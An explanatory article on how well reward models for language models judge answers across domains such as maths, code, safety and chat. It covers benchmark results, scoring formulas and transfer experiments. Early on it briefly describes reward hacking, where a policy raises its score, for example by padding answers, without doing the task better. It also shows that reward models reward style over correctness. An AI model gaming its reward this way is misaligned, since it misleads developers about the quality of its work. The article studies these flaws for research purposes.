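# Cross-domain generalisation of reward models

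## What is a reward model, and what would it take for one to work in every domain?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks the answers a language model gives to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, and to pick the best of several answers it has already written. A domain is a kind of task, such as mathematics, programming, factual questions or open-ended conversation. A single chatbot handles prompts from all of these domains, so a single reward model that judged them all well would be convenient. Most existing reward models judge some domains much better than others. To fix this, researchers have tried giving the reward model a known correct answer, having it reason in writing before it scores, letting it use tools, and combining specialist reward models.

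### The training loop

Training runs as a loop. The language model, which researchers call the policy in this setting, receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. The reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the loop starts again with new prompts. Most versions also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as maximising

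average over prompts of [ average score of the policy's answers − λ × KL ]

where KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the price of moving. The charge is there because a score is only a stand-in for quality. A policy can sometimes raise its score without doing the task any better, for instance by padding its answers, and researchers call this reward hacking.

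In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method for OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one, so ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts.

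*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant without a learned judge. The loop stays the same, but a verifier, here a program that checks the answer, replaces the reward model. The verifier gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The developers also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the verifier alone did better, and the added scores seemed mostly to add noise. This result comes from one benchmark and a 2024 reward model, but it is a reason not to use a learned score where a reliable check exists.

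### What a good score has to track

Reliable checks exist only for some prompts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses a maths question and a coding task to show how checking works.

The maths question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. A program can extract the final number from an answer and compare it with 77, but this does not check the reasoning. An answer that wrongly counts 9 as a prime and omits 2 and 7 also gives 77, so it receives the full reward.

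The coding task asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Many different programs are correct, so the verifier runs tests instead of comparing the code with a reference solution. Lambert's three tests check the function at 0, 1 and 10, so a program that only stored those three values would pass. A good score has to reflect how the code behaves on untested inputs.

Suppose someone writes that their elderly father has had two minor car accidents this year, and asks how to raise the subject of giving up driving. The reply has no final answer to extract and no code to run. A good score has to reflect whether the advice suits this family, whether its claims about licences and medical checks are true, whether the tone would help, and whether something important is missing. Two very different answers may be equally good, and careful readers will disagree about which they prefer.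 Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time on prompts that were mostly open-ended writing and brainstorming. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. An accuracy in the low seventies may therefore be close to the highest the labels allow on tasks like these, but it would be poor on questions like the prime-number one.

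A verifier for any one of these prompts is useless on the other two. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes rule-based rewards as simple and usually stable but tied to their task, and learned reward models as able to serve many tasks but reliant on expensive preference data and prone to overfitting and reward hacking. A general reward model would have to do something like arithmetic on the first prompt, do something like running a program on the second, and make a judgement about people on the third.

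### From preferences to scores

Most reward models that output a number learn it from preference pairs, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

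If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the labeller's choice. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. Reducing the loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

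Only the difference enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and exactly the same loss. In general,

(score A + c) − (score B + c) = score A − score B

for any constant c. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so c can be one number for this prompt and a completely different number for the next, and the loss still does not change. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. That fixes one constant for the whole model, but it does not line the prompts up with each other.

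Such training doesn't put two domains on a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, notes that data comparing poems with poems and code with code, but never one with the other, gives no basis for comparing scores across the two. A reward model could score maths answers between 5 and 7 and poems between −2 and 0, and still rank perfectly within each group. Given a wrong maths answer scored 5 and an excellent poem scored 0, the formula would predict a 99% preference for the maths answer. In a real network, the offsets between domains won't be random, since the same weights score everything and similar inputs tend to get similar scores, but no training pair corrects them.

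The lack of a common scale across prompts matters little for the training loop itself. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises the average reward on that prompt equally for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Some algorithms remove the constant. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), widely used for training on reasoning tasks, does so by measuring each answer against the average score of the answers sampled for that prompt. The missing scale does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to keep only training examples that score above 3 or to find the domain where the policy is worst. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that a single score is not a probability of being correct. Uses that need a probability, such as deciding when a safety filter should step in, require a separate calibration step.

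The size of the gaps is a separate problem, which subtracting an average does not solve. The best-fitting gap is 1 if 73 of every 100 labellers prefer A, and about 4.6 if 99 do. Maths pairs with clear-cut labels will therefore tend to have wider gaps than pairs of advice, even in a perfectly fitted model, and the maths will have more influence on a policy trained on both unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

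### Kinds of reward model

The models described so far are scalar reward models. They are usually language models with a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. A generative reward model instead writes a judgement, and a program extracts the score or the preferred answer from the text. Semi-scalar models produce a written critique and a separate number.

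*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a scalar model normally gives an answer the same score every time, whereas a generative model can write several different judgements of the same answer, and their scores can be added up. A later section covers how developers train generative models and whether writing out a judgement improves the verdict.

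Reward models also differ in how they judge answers. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score. A pairwise model compares two answers and picks the better one, which makes it awkward to use when there is only one answer to judge, or many. For this reason, Liu and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for their general-purpose model, which writes out scores from 1 to 10 as text. Using the same range for every domain does not by itself guarantee that a 7 for a poem means the same as a 7 for a proof.

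Reward models also differ in how much of the answer one score covers. An outcome reward model scores the whole answer, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step. On the prime-number question, a good process model would give a low score to the step that lists 9 as a prime, even though the total is right. To rank whole answers, the step scores have to be combined into one number, and Lambert lists the mean and the minimum among the options. The minimum is stricter, because one bad step is enough to give the whole answer a low score.

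Lambert also notes a narrower use of "outcome reward model", for a model that learns from answers individually labelled correct or incorrect and predicts the probability that an answer is correct. This training provides a common scale, because a well-calibrated 90% means the same thing in algebra and in programming. But it requires tasks with a correct result, so it can't be used for the example of the father's driving.

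### Three meanings of generalisation

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks are harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether the reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. This resembles best-of-N, a common use of reward models in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user keeps the highest-scoring one.

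When a paper reports that a reward model "generalises across domains", it may mean any of three things.

**Transfer** is accuracy on domains that were absent from the reward model's training. For example, a researcher might train on pairs of maths solutions and test on pairs of legal answers. But a reward model usually starts as a language model that has already read text from nearly every domain, so the new domain is absent only from the preference data. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of starting model had a very large effect in mathematics. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones ten times larger built on Llama 3.1. A good result on a new domain may therefore reflect what the starting model knew more than what the preference training taught.

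**Balance** means similar accuracy across domains after training on many of them. An average can hide a lack of balance. A reward model with 95% accuracy on chat, 95% on safety and 50% on maths has the same average as one with 80% on each, but it is no better than chance on maths. Balance also does not show that a model transfers, since the model could learn each domain separately and still fail on a new one.

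A reward model has **training value** if a policy trained on its scores gets better in each domain. Benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence of this than it seems, partly because the policy keeps changing during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that training moves the policy towards answers less and less like those the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

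Razin and colleagues give another reason, which applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but learning also depends on their spread, which the researchers measure as the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. If those answers all score nearly the same, the algorithm has almost no signal to learn from. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten.

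To test the idea, researchers took the reward function that defined the "true" reward in their experiment and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Ordinary reward models raised the true reward faster, even though they were only 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. Their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The squeezed model is an artificial case, and the "true" reward was itself another reward model, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. Accuracy still matters. In longer runs with the less accurate models, the true reward levelled off earlier and could fall, and the best predictor of early gains was a combination of variance and accuracy.

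Razin and colleagues drew their conclusions about different policies, not different domains. But they define reward variance for each prompt, so their argument extends easily to domains. A reward model could rank answers correctly in both chat and maths, but spread its scores widely on chat and hardly at all on maths. The policy would then improve mostly at chat. This problem does not arise with best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because picking the top answer needs only the right order.

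Malik and colleagues found much the same split in practice. Across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection. When they used 17 reward models to train a policy, the benchmark helped identify the poor ones, but reward models scoring between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good policies. However, results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and they also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy, even if its benchmark score was high.

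## How uneven are reward models across domains?

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on chat, maths, code and safety. The highest scorer, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better answer in 95.7% of the safety comparisons, 69.5% of chat, 60.6% of maths and 54.5% of code. Guessing would get 50%. Scores like these are the usual evidence for domain bias, which means that a reward model's accuracy varies across domains.

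A reward model that scores higher on safety than on code isn't necessarily better at judging safety, because the safety pairs may be easier. But if two reward models are tested on the same pairs, and one scores higher on code while the other scores higher on safety, the difficulty of the pairs does not explain the difference. The source of the pairs also matters when interpreting the scores.

### How the benchmarks make their pairs

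RewardBench, released in 2024, is the most widely used benchmark for reward models. It takes its prompts and answers from existing tests of chat, safety, maths and programming, so the two answers in many pairs have different authors. Liu, Yao and colleagues object that benchmark builders often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. On the maths pairs, a reward model can score well by telling human writing from GPT-4's. According to *AceMath* (2024), a report on a family of language and reward models for mathematics, a person wrote each correct solution and GPT-4 wrote each wrong one.

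RM-Bench avoids most of this by using GPT-4o for nearly all of its answers. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt, checked them against known results or unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong. For chat, they had factual errors inserted into good answers, and people confirmed the errors. The exception is safety, where the harmful answers came from a Llama model with its safeguards removed. In those pairs one answer refuses and the other complies, a difference that is far easier to see than a wrong line in a program.

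The researchers then had GPT-4o produce each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison counts as easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

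For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which makes it less likely that a reward model has seen them. The method of deciding which answer is right depends on the domain:

- For factuality, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- For precise instruction following, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked the answers.
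- For maths, a majority vote among sampled answers proposed the correct result, and the researchers then checked every example by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o graded answers against written rubrics, and the researchers verified them. Each prompt has one answer that declines and three that comply.
- For "focus", the three wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they miss the point of the original.
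- For "ties", questions have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should separate right from wrong more widely than it separates the right answers from each other.

One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) consists of votes by people comparing chatbots' answers. The other, PPE Correctness, pairs right and wrong answers to questions from five established tests: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (hard science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Malik and colleagues point out that developers use these same tests to evaluate policies, so some of the apparent success of a reward model chosen for its PPE score may come from familiar questions.

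RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness on real users' prompts, but a language model decided which answers were better, so a high score means that the reward model agrees with that language model. JudgeBench, a benchmark for language models acting as judges, has only 90 maths pairs and 73 code pairs. A score of 60% on 73 pairs has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

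How the pairs are built can by itself create gaps between domains. While building their factuality set, Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught deliberately planted errors more easily than errors language models had made naturally. RM-Bench uses planted errors in chat and natural ones in maths and code, which may explain some of the difference between its chat and maths scores.

### One starting model, several reward models

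The best controlled comparison comes from Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, who built several kinds of reward model from the same starting model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. The table below compares a scalar model, a semi-scalar model and two generative ones, including their own pointwise model, DeepSeek-GRM.

| Pairs | Scalar | Semi-scalar | Generative, pairwise | Generative, pointwise (DeepSeek-GRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
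| MMLU-Pro | 68.8 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| MATH | 73.2 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| GPQA | 56.8 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 68.8 | 59.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| IFEval | 66.0 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| **PPE Correctness, average** | 66.7 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| PPE human preference | 68.3 | 67.1 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| RMB helpfulness | 83.0 | 81.1 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| RMB harmlessness | 51.0 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 76.1 |

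*Pairwise accuracy in per cent; guessing gets 50.*

The scalar model won all five categories of PPE Correctness. Its largest lead was in code, where both generative models were at chance. Sampling 32 judgements from DeepSeek-GRM and adding up the scores left its score on code at 49.9%. The order reversed on harmlessness, where the scalar model was at chance and DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1%. The semi-scalar model scored between them on both code and harmlessness. A second scalar model, which compared two answers directly, showed the same pattern as the first, scoring 63.1% on code and 55.5% on harmlessness.

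Difficulty can't explain this reversal, since all the models judged the same pairs. The labels might explain some of it, because a language model chose the better answers in RMB and generative reward models could share its biases. But the same kind of judge labelled RMB's helpfulness pairs, where the scalar model was slightly ahead. As on RMB's harmlessness pairs, the generative model did better on RewardBench's safety pairs, with DeepSeek-GRM scoring 88.0% and the two scalar models 75.7% and 52.3%.

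All the models used the same preference data, but DeepSeek-GRM also trained on about 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 sampled judgements. The gaps may therefore reflect this extra training as well as the form of the output.

Neither DeepSeek-GRM nor the scalar model performed consistently well across domains. Across the five correctness categories and the two RMB categories, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 80.5%, and the scalar model's ranged from 51.0% to 83.0%. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that DeepSeek-GRM performs well without severe domain bias.

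The paper's RewardBench totals for the two scalar models also appear to be swapped, because each total matches the average of the other model's category scores. If so, the main scalar model's average over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE rises from 68.6% to 70.0%, about the same as DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9% from a single judgement. The category scores may have been swapped instead, in which case the published averages are correct. Neither possibility affects the PPE and RMB results above.

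Scalar models can do well on some safety tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another scalar model built on Gemma, scored 94.2% on RewardBench 2's safety prompts. The preferred answer in that set is always the refusal, so the set may suit a reward model that scores refusals highly, but the score shows how much safety results depend on the test.

Preference data can also reverse which of two domains a reward model scores higher on. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two collections of preferences. The best model trained on the Skywork collection scored 93.7% on focus and 62.9% on factuality, while the best one trained on the Tulu collection scored 71.3% on focus and 74.3% on factuality.

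### Scores by domain in 2025 and 2026

The leading models on RewardBench 2 in 2025 were uneven in different ways. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small scalar model, had the highest average. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, by 98.4% to 80.5% on focus and by 96.7% to 88.1% on safety, but Gemini won on maths by 89.8% to 77.6%. Both were weaker at precise instruction following (66.3% for Skywork and 61.9% for Gemini), where most of the other leading models scored below 55% and guessing would score 25%. General language models have improved a great deal at maths since then, so Gemini's maths score probably understates what a prompted frontier model can do now.

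More recently, *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing open generative reward models, all with about 7 billion parameters, under the same protocol.

| Reward model | RM-Bench safety | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | RewardBench maths | RewardBench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 87.2 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 64.4 | 80.1 |
| CompassJudger-2 | 90.0 | 62.4 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 91.3 |
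| RISE-Judge | 90.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 99.3 | 89.7 |
| RM-NLHF | 82.4 | 77.4 | 58.2 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | 91.2 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) | 84.3 | 84.1 | 56.5 | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 89.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent; guessing gets 50.*

On RM-Bench code, all seven small models score between 51.8% and 58.2%. The 20 leading reward models of 2024 scored between 49.6% and 59.4%, so this generation of small models made no visible progress. The benchmark has only 228 code prompts, with nine comparisons each, so the standard error is somewhere between 1 and 3 points, and the lowest scores are hard to tell from guessing. Su and colleagues used a method for merging specialist models, and their best new model reached 60.6%.

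Maths scores have moved further, although not for every model. The two RM-R1 models were trained the same way from different starting models. The one built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had already learned to reason at length, scores 21 points higher on maths and 7 points lower on safety than the one built on Qwen2.5-Instruct. Much of the maths advantage existed before reward training, when DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 82.5% on these maths comparisons and Qwen2.5-Instruct 60.0%.

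The last two columns of the table give reason to distrust any single score for a domain. CompassJudger-2 gets 91.3% on RewardBench code and 54.7% on RM-Bench code. On other sets of code pairs it gets 83.3% (RMB), 70.1% (Themis, a benchmark with nearly 9,000 code examples) and 60.3% (JudgeBench). This 36.6-point range across code benchmarks is about as wide as the gap between its safety and code scores within RM-Bench.

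RISE-Judge is the starkest case, scoring 99.3% on RewardBench maths but 59.8% on RM-Bench maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the family RISE-Judge is built on, scores 62.6% and 60.0%, so RISE-Judge is 37 points ahead on RewardBench, the older benchmark, and level on RM-Bench. RISE-Judge does beat the chat model on the maths in RewardBench 2 (54.6% to 39.9%) and JudgeBench (70.0% to 55.6%), so its training seems to have helped with maths, but much less than its RewardBench score suggests.

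A high overall score on RewardBench does not always carry over to other benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.1% on RewardBench but 56.6% on each part of PPE. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. The team suspects that some developers had, in effect, tuned their models to the first version.

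### What the reward models respond to

An example in *RM-BENCH* shows how style can outweigh content. A reward model built on Llama 3 scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly links the thought experiment to quantum superposition and scored 4.48. The second is identical except that it wrongly names quantum entanglement, and it scored 4.47. The third repeats the mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored highest, at 4.66.

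Across the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. It got only 28.4% of the hard maths comparisons right and 30.7% of the hard code ones. Random guessing would get 50%. The model did worse because it often chose answers by their formatting.

A near-chance average could therefore come from a reward model that cannot tell right code from wrong, or from one that partly can but prefers the wrong answer when it looks better. Skywork-Reward's 54.5% average on code breaks down into roughly 66% on the easy and normal comparisons combined and 31% on the hard ones. The chance-level results on PPE's code pairs are easier to interpret, because nobody rewrote those answers to make style conflict with content.

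High accuracy on hard comparisons doesn't prove good judgement. Of the 20 leading models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on hard comparisons, at 69.4%, but it got only 57.5% of the easy ones right. It seems to favour plainer answers, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one.

Who wrote a solution can mislead a reward model as much as how it is formatted. RewardMATH, another benchmark from 2024, replaces RewardBench's human-written solutions with GPT-4's rewrites and compares each rewrite with nine wrong solutions written by language models, so guessing scores 10%. *AceMath* compiles results on both benchmarks. ArmoRM, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores 98.7% on RewardBench's maths pairs but 20.5% on RewardMATH. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 96.9% and 22.2%.

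Ranking the correct solution above nine wrong ones is harder than ranking it above one, but that explains only a little of the fall. If ArmoRM had an independent 98.7% chance of ranking the correct solution above each wrong one, it would rank it above all nine about 89% of the time. GPT-4o's results also suggest that something other than mathematical ability produced the high scores. As a judge on the RewardBench pairs, it scored only 72.5%, far below ArmoRM, yet it scored higher than ArmoRM on RewardMATH, with 26.0%. It seems unlikely that a difference in mathematical ability would favour ArmoRM on one set and GPT-4o on the other.

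The RewardMATH paper raises a more specific suspicion, repeated in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), that RewardBench's correct solutions consistently have fewer steps than its wrong ones. A reward model that preferred short solutions would then do well on RewardBench without checking any mathematics.

Scores fell less for reward models built for maths. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and AceMath-72B-RM, both far larger than ArmoRM, each scored above 95% on the RewardBench pairs and close to 69% on RewardMATH. These specialists also beat general models when *AceMath* had reward models choose among eight solutions to problems from seven maths tests. Choosing the most common final answer, without a reward model, was right 65.0% of the time. Four general reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench did worse, at 61.3% to 62.8%, while the two specialists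 got 68.5% and 69.5%. A perfect judge would have got 77.2%, because sometimes none of the eight solutions was right. Two of the four general models were Skywork models, and half of their training data was mathematical, so a simple lack of maths examples does not explain their results.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

RewardBench 2 scores predict fairly well how good a reward model is at choosing among finished answers. Malik and colleagues found a strong overall correlation between these scores and results in best-of-16 selection, and it also holds to some extent within domains. Scores on the maths part of the benchmark predicted results on maths and coding tests especially well. Factuality scores had the highest correlation with downstream results overall, while focus and ties scores had lower ones, perhaps because none of the downstream tests measured those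 skills.

In training, starting the reward model and the policy from different models did enough harm to reverse the reward models' ranking. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before reinforcement learning. A reward model built on that same policy scored only 49.8 on RewardBench 2 but raised the average to 60.2. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on the benchmark and gave the best result of all 17 reward models in best-of-16 selection, but training on its scores raised the policy's average only to 54.5. The two starting models are closely related, since both descend from Llama 3.1 8B.

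Choosing a reward model by its score on a different benchmark would not have helped. The three Llama-based reward models also had the highest scores on RewardBench and PPE Correctness, and ranked at or near the top on RM-Bench, yet all three produced weaker policies than the 49.8 model. Across the 17 reward models, scores on the different benchmarks correlated at 0.89 or higher. Some of that agreement is due to a few reward models that the researchers had deliberately made bad, which scored poorly on every benchmark.

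Liu, Yao and colleagues report that reward models' RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the results of policies trained with them on maths, code and safety tests, against 0.21 for RewardBench scores. But they tested only four reward models, and the RM-Bench correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also used normal accuracy for code but hard accuracy for maths and safety.

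Neither experiment settles whether a reward model that is weak in one domain limits the policy's performance in that domain. Malik and colleagues average their training results over nine tests, so a gain in chat could hide a loss in code. To answer the question, researchers would need to train the same policy separately with each of several reward models that have opposite strengths, such as DeepSeek's scalar and generative ones, and report results for code and harmlessness separately.

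## Does training on one domain improve judgement in others?

Reliable labels are cheap to collect for mathematics and programming but expensive for law or everyday advice. If a reward model trained on maths or code could also judge well in other domains, developers would need much less preference data in the expensive ones.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether training on one domain improves judgement in others. Process reward models trained on maths barely help to pick better answers to law and philosophy questions. But extra training on code has raised a reward model's accuracy on chat, and another reward model got worse at difficult chat comparisons when its developers left out the maths data.

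### Maths-trained models on 14 subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested process reward models trained to score steps using only maths solutions. They drew 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro and removed 41 duplicates. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote many step-by-step solutions to each question. The reward models then helped choose a final answer from 16 of the solutions to each question.

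The choice worked by weighted majority voting. Ordinary majority voting takes the most common final answer, while the weighted version adds up scores instead of counting votes:

weight of an answer = sum, over the solutions that reach it, of each solution's lowest step score

Suppose seven solutions reach answer A, each with a lowest step score of 0.3, and five reach answer B, each with 0.6. A wins the ordinary vote, but B wins by 3.0 to 2.1 when each vote is weighted by its solution's lowest step score. A reward model that gave every solution the same score would reproduce the ordinary vote, so any gain over that vote comes from differences in the scores.

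| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM (maths only) | LlamaPRM800K (maths only) | VersaPRM (all subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Business | 61.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
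| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Other | 55.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

*Accuracy of the ordinary vote in per cent, and points gained by weighting the votes.*

The two maths-only models in the table were trained on PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions in which people labelled the steps. The Qwen model gains nearly 5 points in maths and 2 to 3 in physics and chemistry. One question is worth about 0.7 points in each subject, so the model's gains in law, history and philosophy come to about half a question or less. Three other maths-trained models did no better overall. The paper's abstract lists a 1.3-point gain in law for the Qwen model, but in the full results that figure belongs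 to a different model, Math-Shepherd. Best-of-N was a harsher test, because a single badly scored solution can decide the answer. With best-of-N, the existing open maths models did not beat the ordinary vote outside maths.

The raw gains somewhat exaggerate the drop outside maths, because some subjects leave less room for improvement. Even VersaPRM, which was trained on history questions, gains only 1.5 points in history. A fairer measure may be the share of VersaPRM's gain that LlamaPRM800K, the model it started from, achieves with maths training alone. That share is 46% in maths, 34% in the four subjects Zeng and colleagues class as close to maths (physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science), and 26% in the rest, so transfer is still weak on this measure but not zero.

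### What the multi-subject data changed

To make VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues trained LlamaPRM800K further on solutions from all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and about 84,000 solutions passed the filters. A larger Llama model, given the correct answer and written criteria, was then used to find the first bad step in each. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the "no error" verdicts and 70% of the "error" verdicts. Despite the labelling errors, training on this data raised the gain in law from 1.0 to 7.9 points.

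VersaPRM's results do not show transfer, however, because it was trained on the subjects it was tested on, with questions from the same collection and solutions by the same language model. It might have learned little more than the format. To check, the researchers trained one model on only the maths part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The model trained on the mixed sample did better outside maths and slightly better in maths too, so familiarity with the format does not fully explain the results. A later section covers pooled training on several domains.

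Another comparison tests transfer more directly. One version of VersaPRM was trained from LlamaPRM800K and another from the ordinary Llama chat model, which had never learned to score maths steps. The earlier maths training made the model better at judging maths but made no visible difference in the other subjects once the model had examples from them.

### Training on coherence between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) starts from the idea that ordinary step labels tie a reward model to the facts of its training domain. A conventional process reward model reads the question and all the steps so far, and learns whether the newest step is correct. ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, and learns whether the current step follows properly. Its developers kept VersaPRM's starting model and training solutions but had GPT-4o-mini relabel the steps. The new labels placed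 the first error earlier in 43% of solutions, and marked an error in a quarter of the solutions previously labelled fully correct.

In the nine subjects furthest from maths, ContextPRM gained 6.5 points over the ordinary vote, while VersaPRM gained 2.2. The size of this lead is uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives VersaPRM's gain as 2.7 points, and Zeng and colleagues measured 3.3 with 16 solutions per question. In maths, ContextPRM was 2.2 points behind VersaPRM.

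The developers also tested the two changes separately. In the nine subjects, the new labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's result and the new training method alone added 1.1, while the two together added 4.3. Most of the gain therefore depends on using both, and the paper does not establish why.

ContextPRM probably learned more than coherence. The labelling rules still count a factual error as a bad step, and one of the paper's examples of success involves a factual error. The question asks which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The correct answer is riboflavin, but a step in one solution claims that biotin is the crucial vitamin. VersaPRM scored that step 0.98 and ContextPRM scored it 0.01. The error does not disrupt the flow of the argument, so detecting it requires some knowledge of biochemistry.

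The developers then trained a separate model on each subject and tested each model on all the subjects. The results are the most systematic evidence on which domains transfer. The average gain over the ordinary vote was 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 after philosophy, 2.9 after health, 1.7 after physics and 1.2 after history. *ContextPRM* attributes this order to logic-intensive subjects teaching more than knowledge-intensive ones. The explanation is less convincing because the paper has no independent measure of logical intensity. It counts health as logic-intensive and physics as knowledge-intensive, which is not how most people would classify them.

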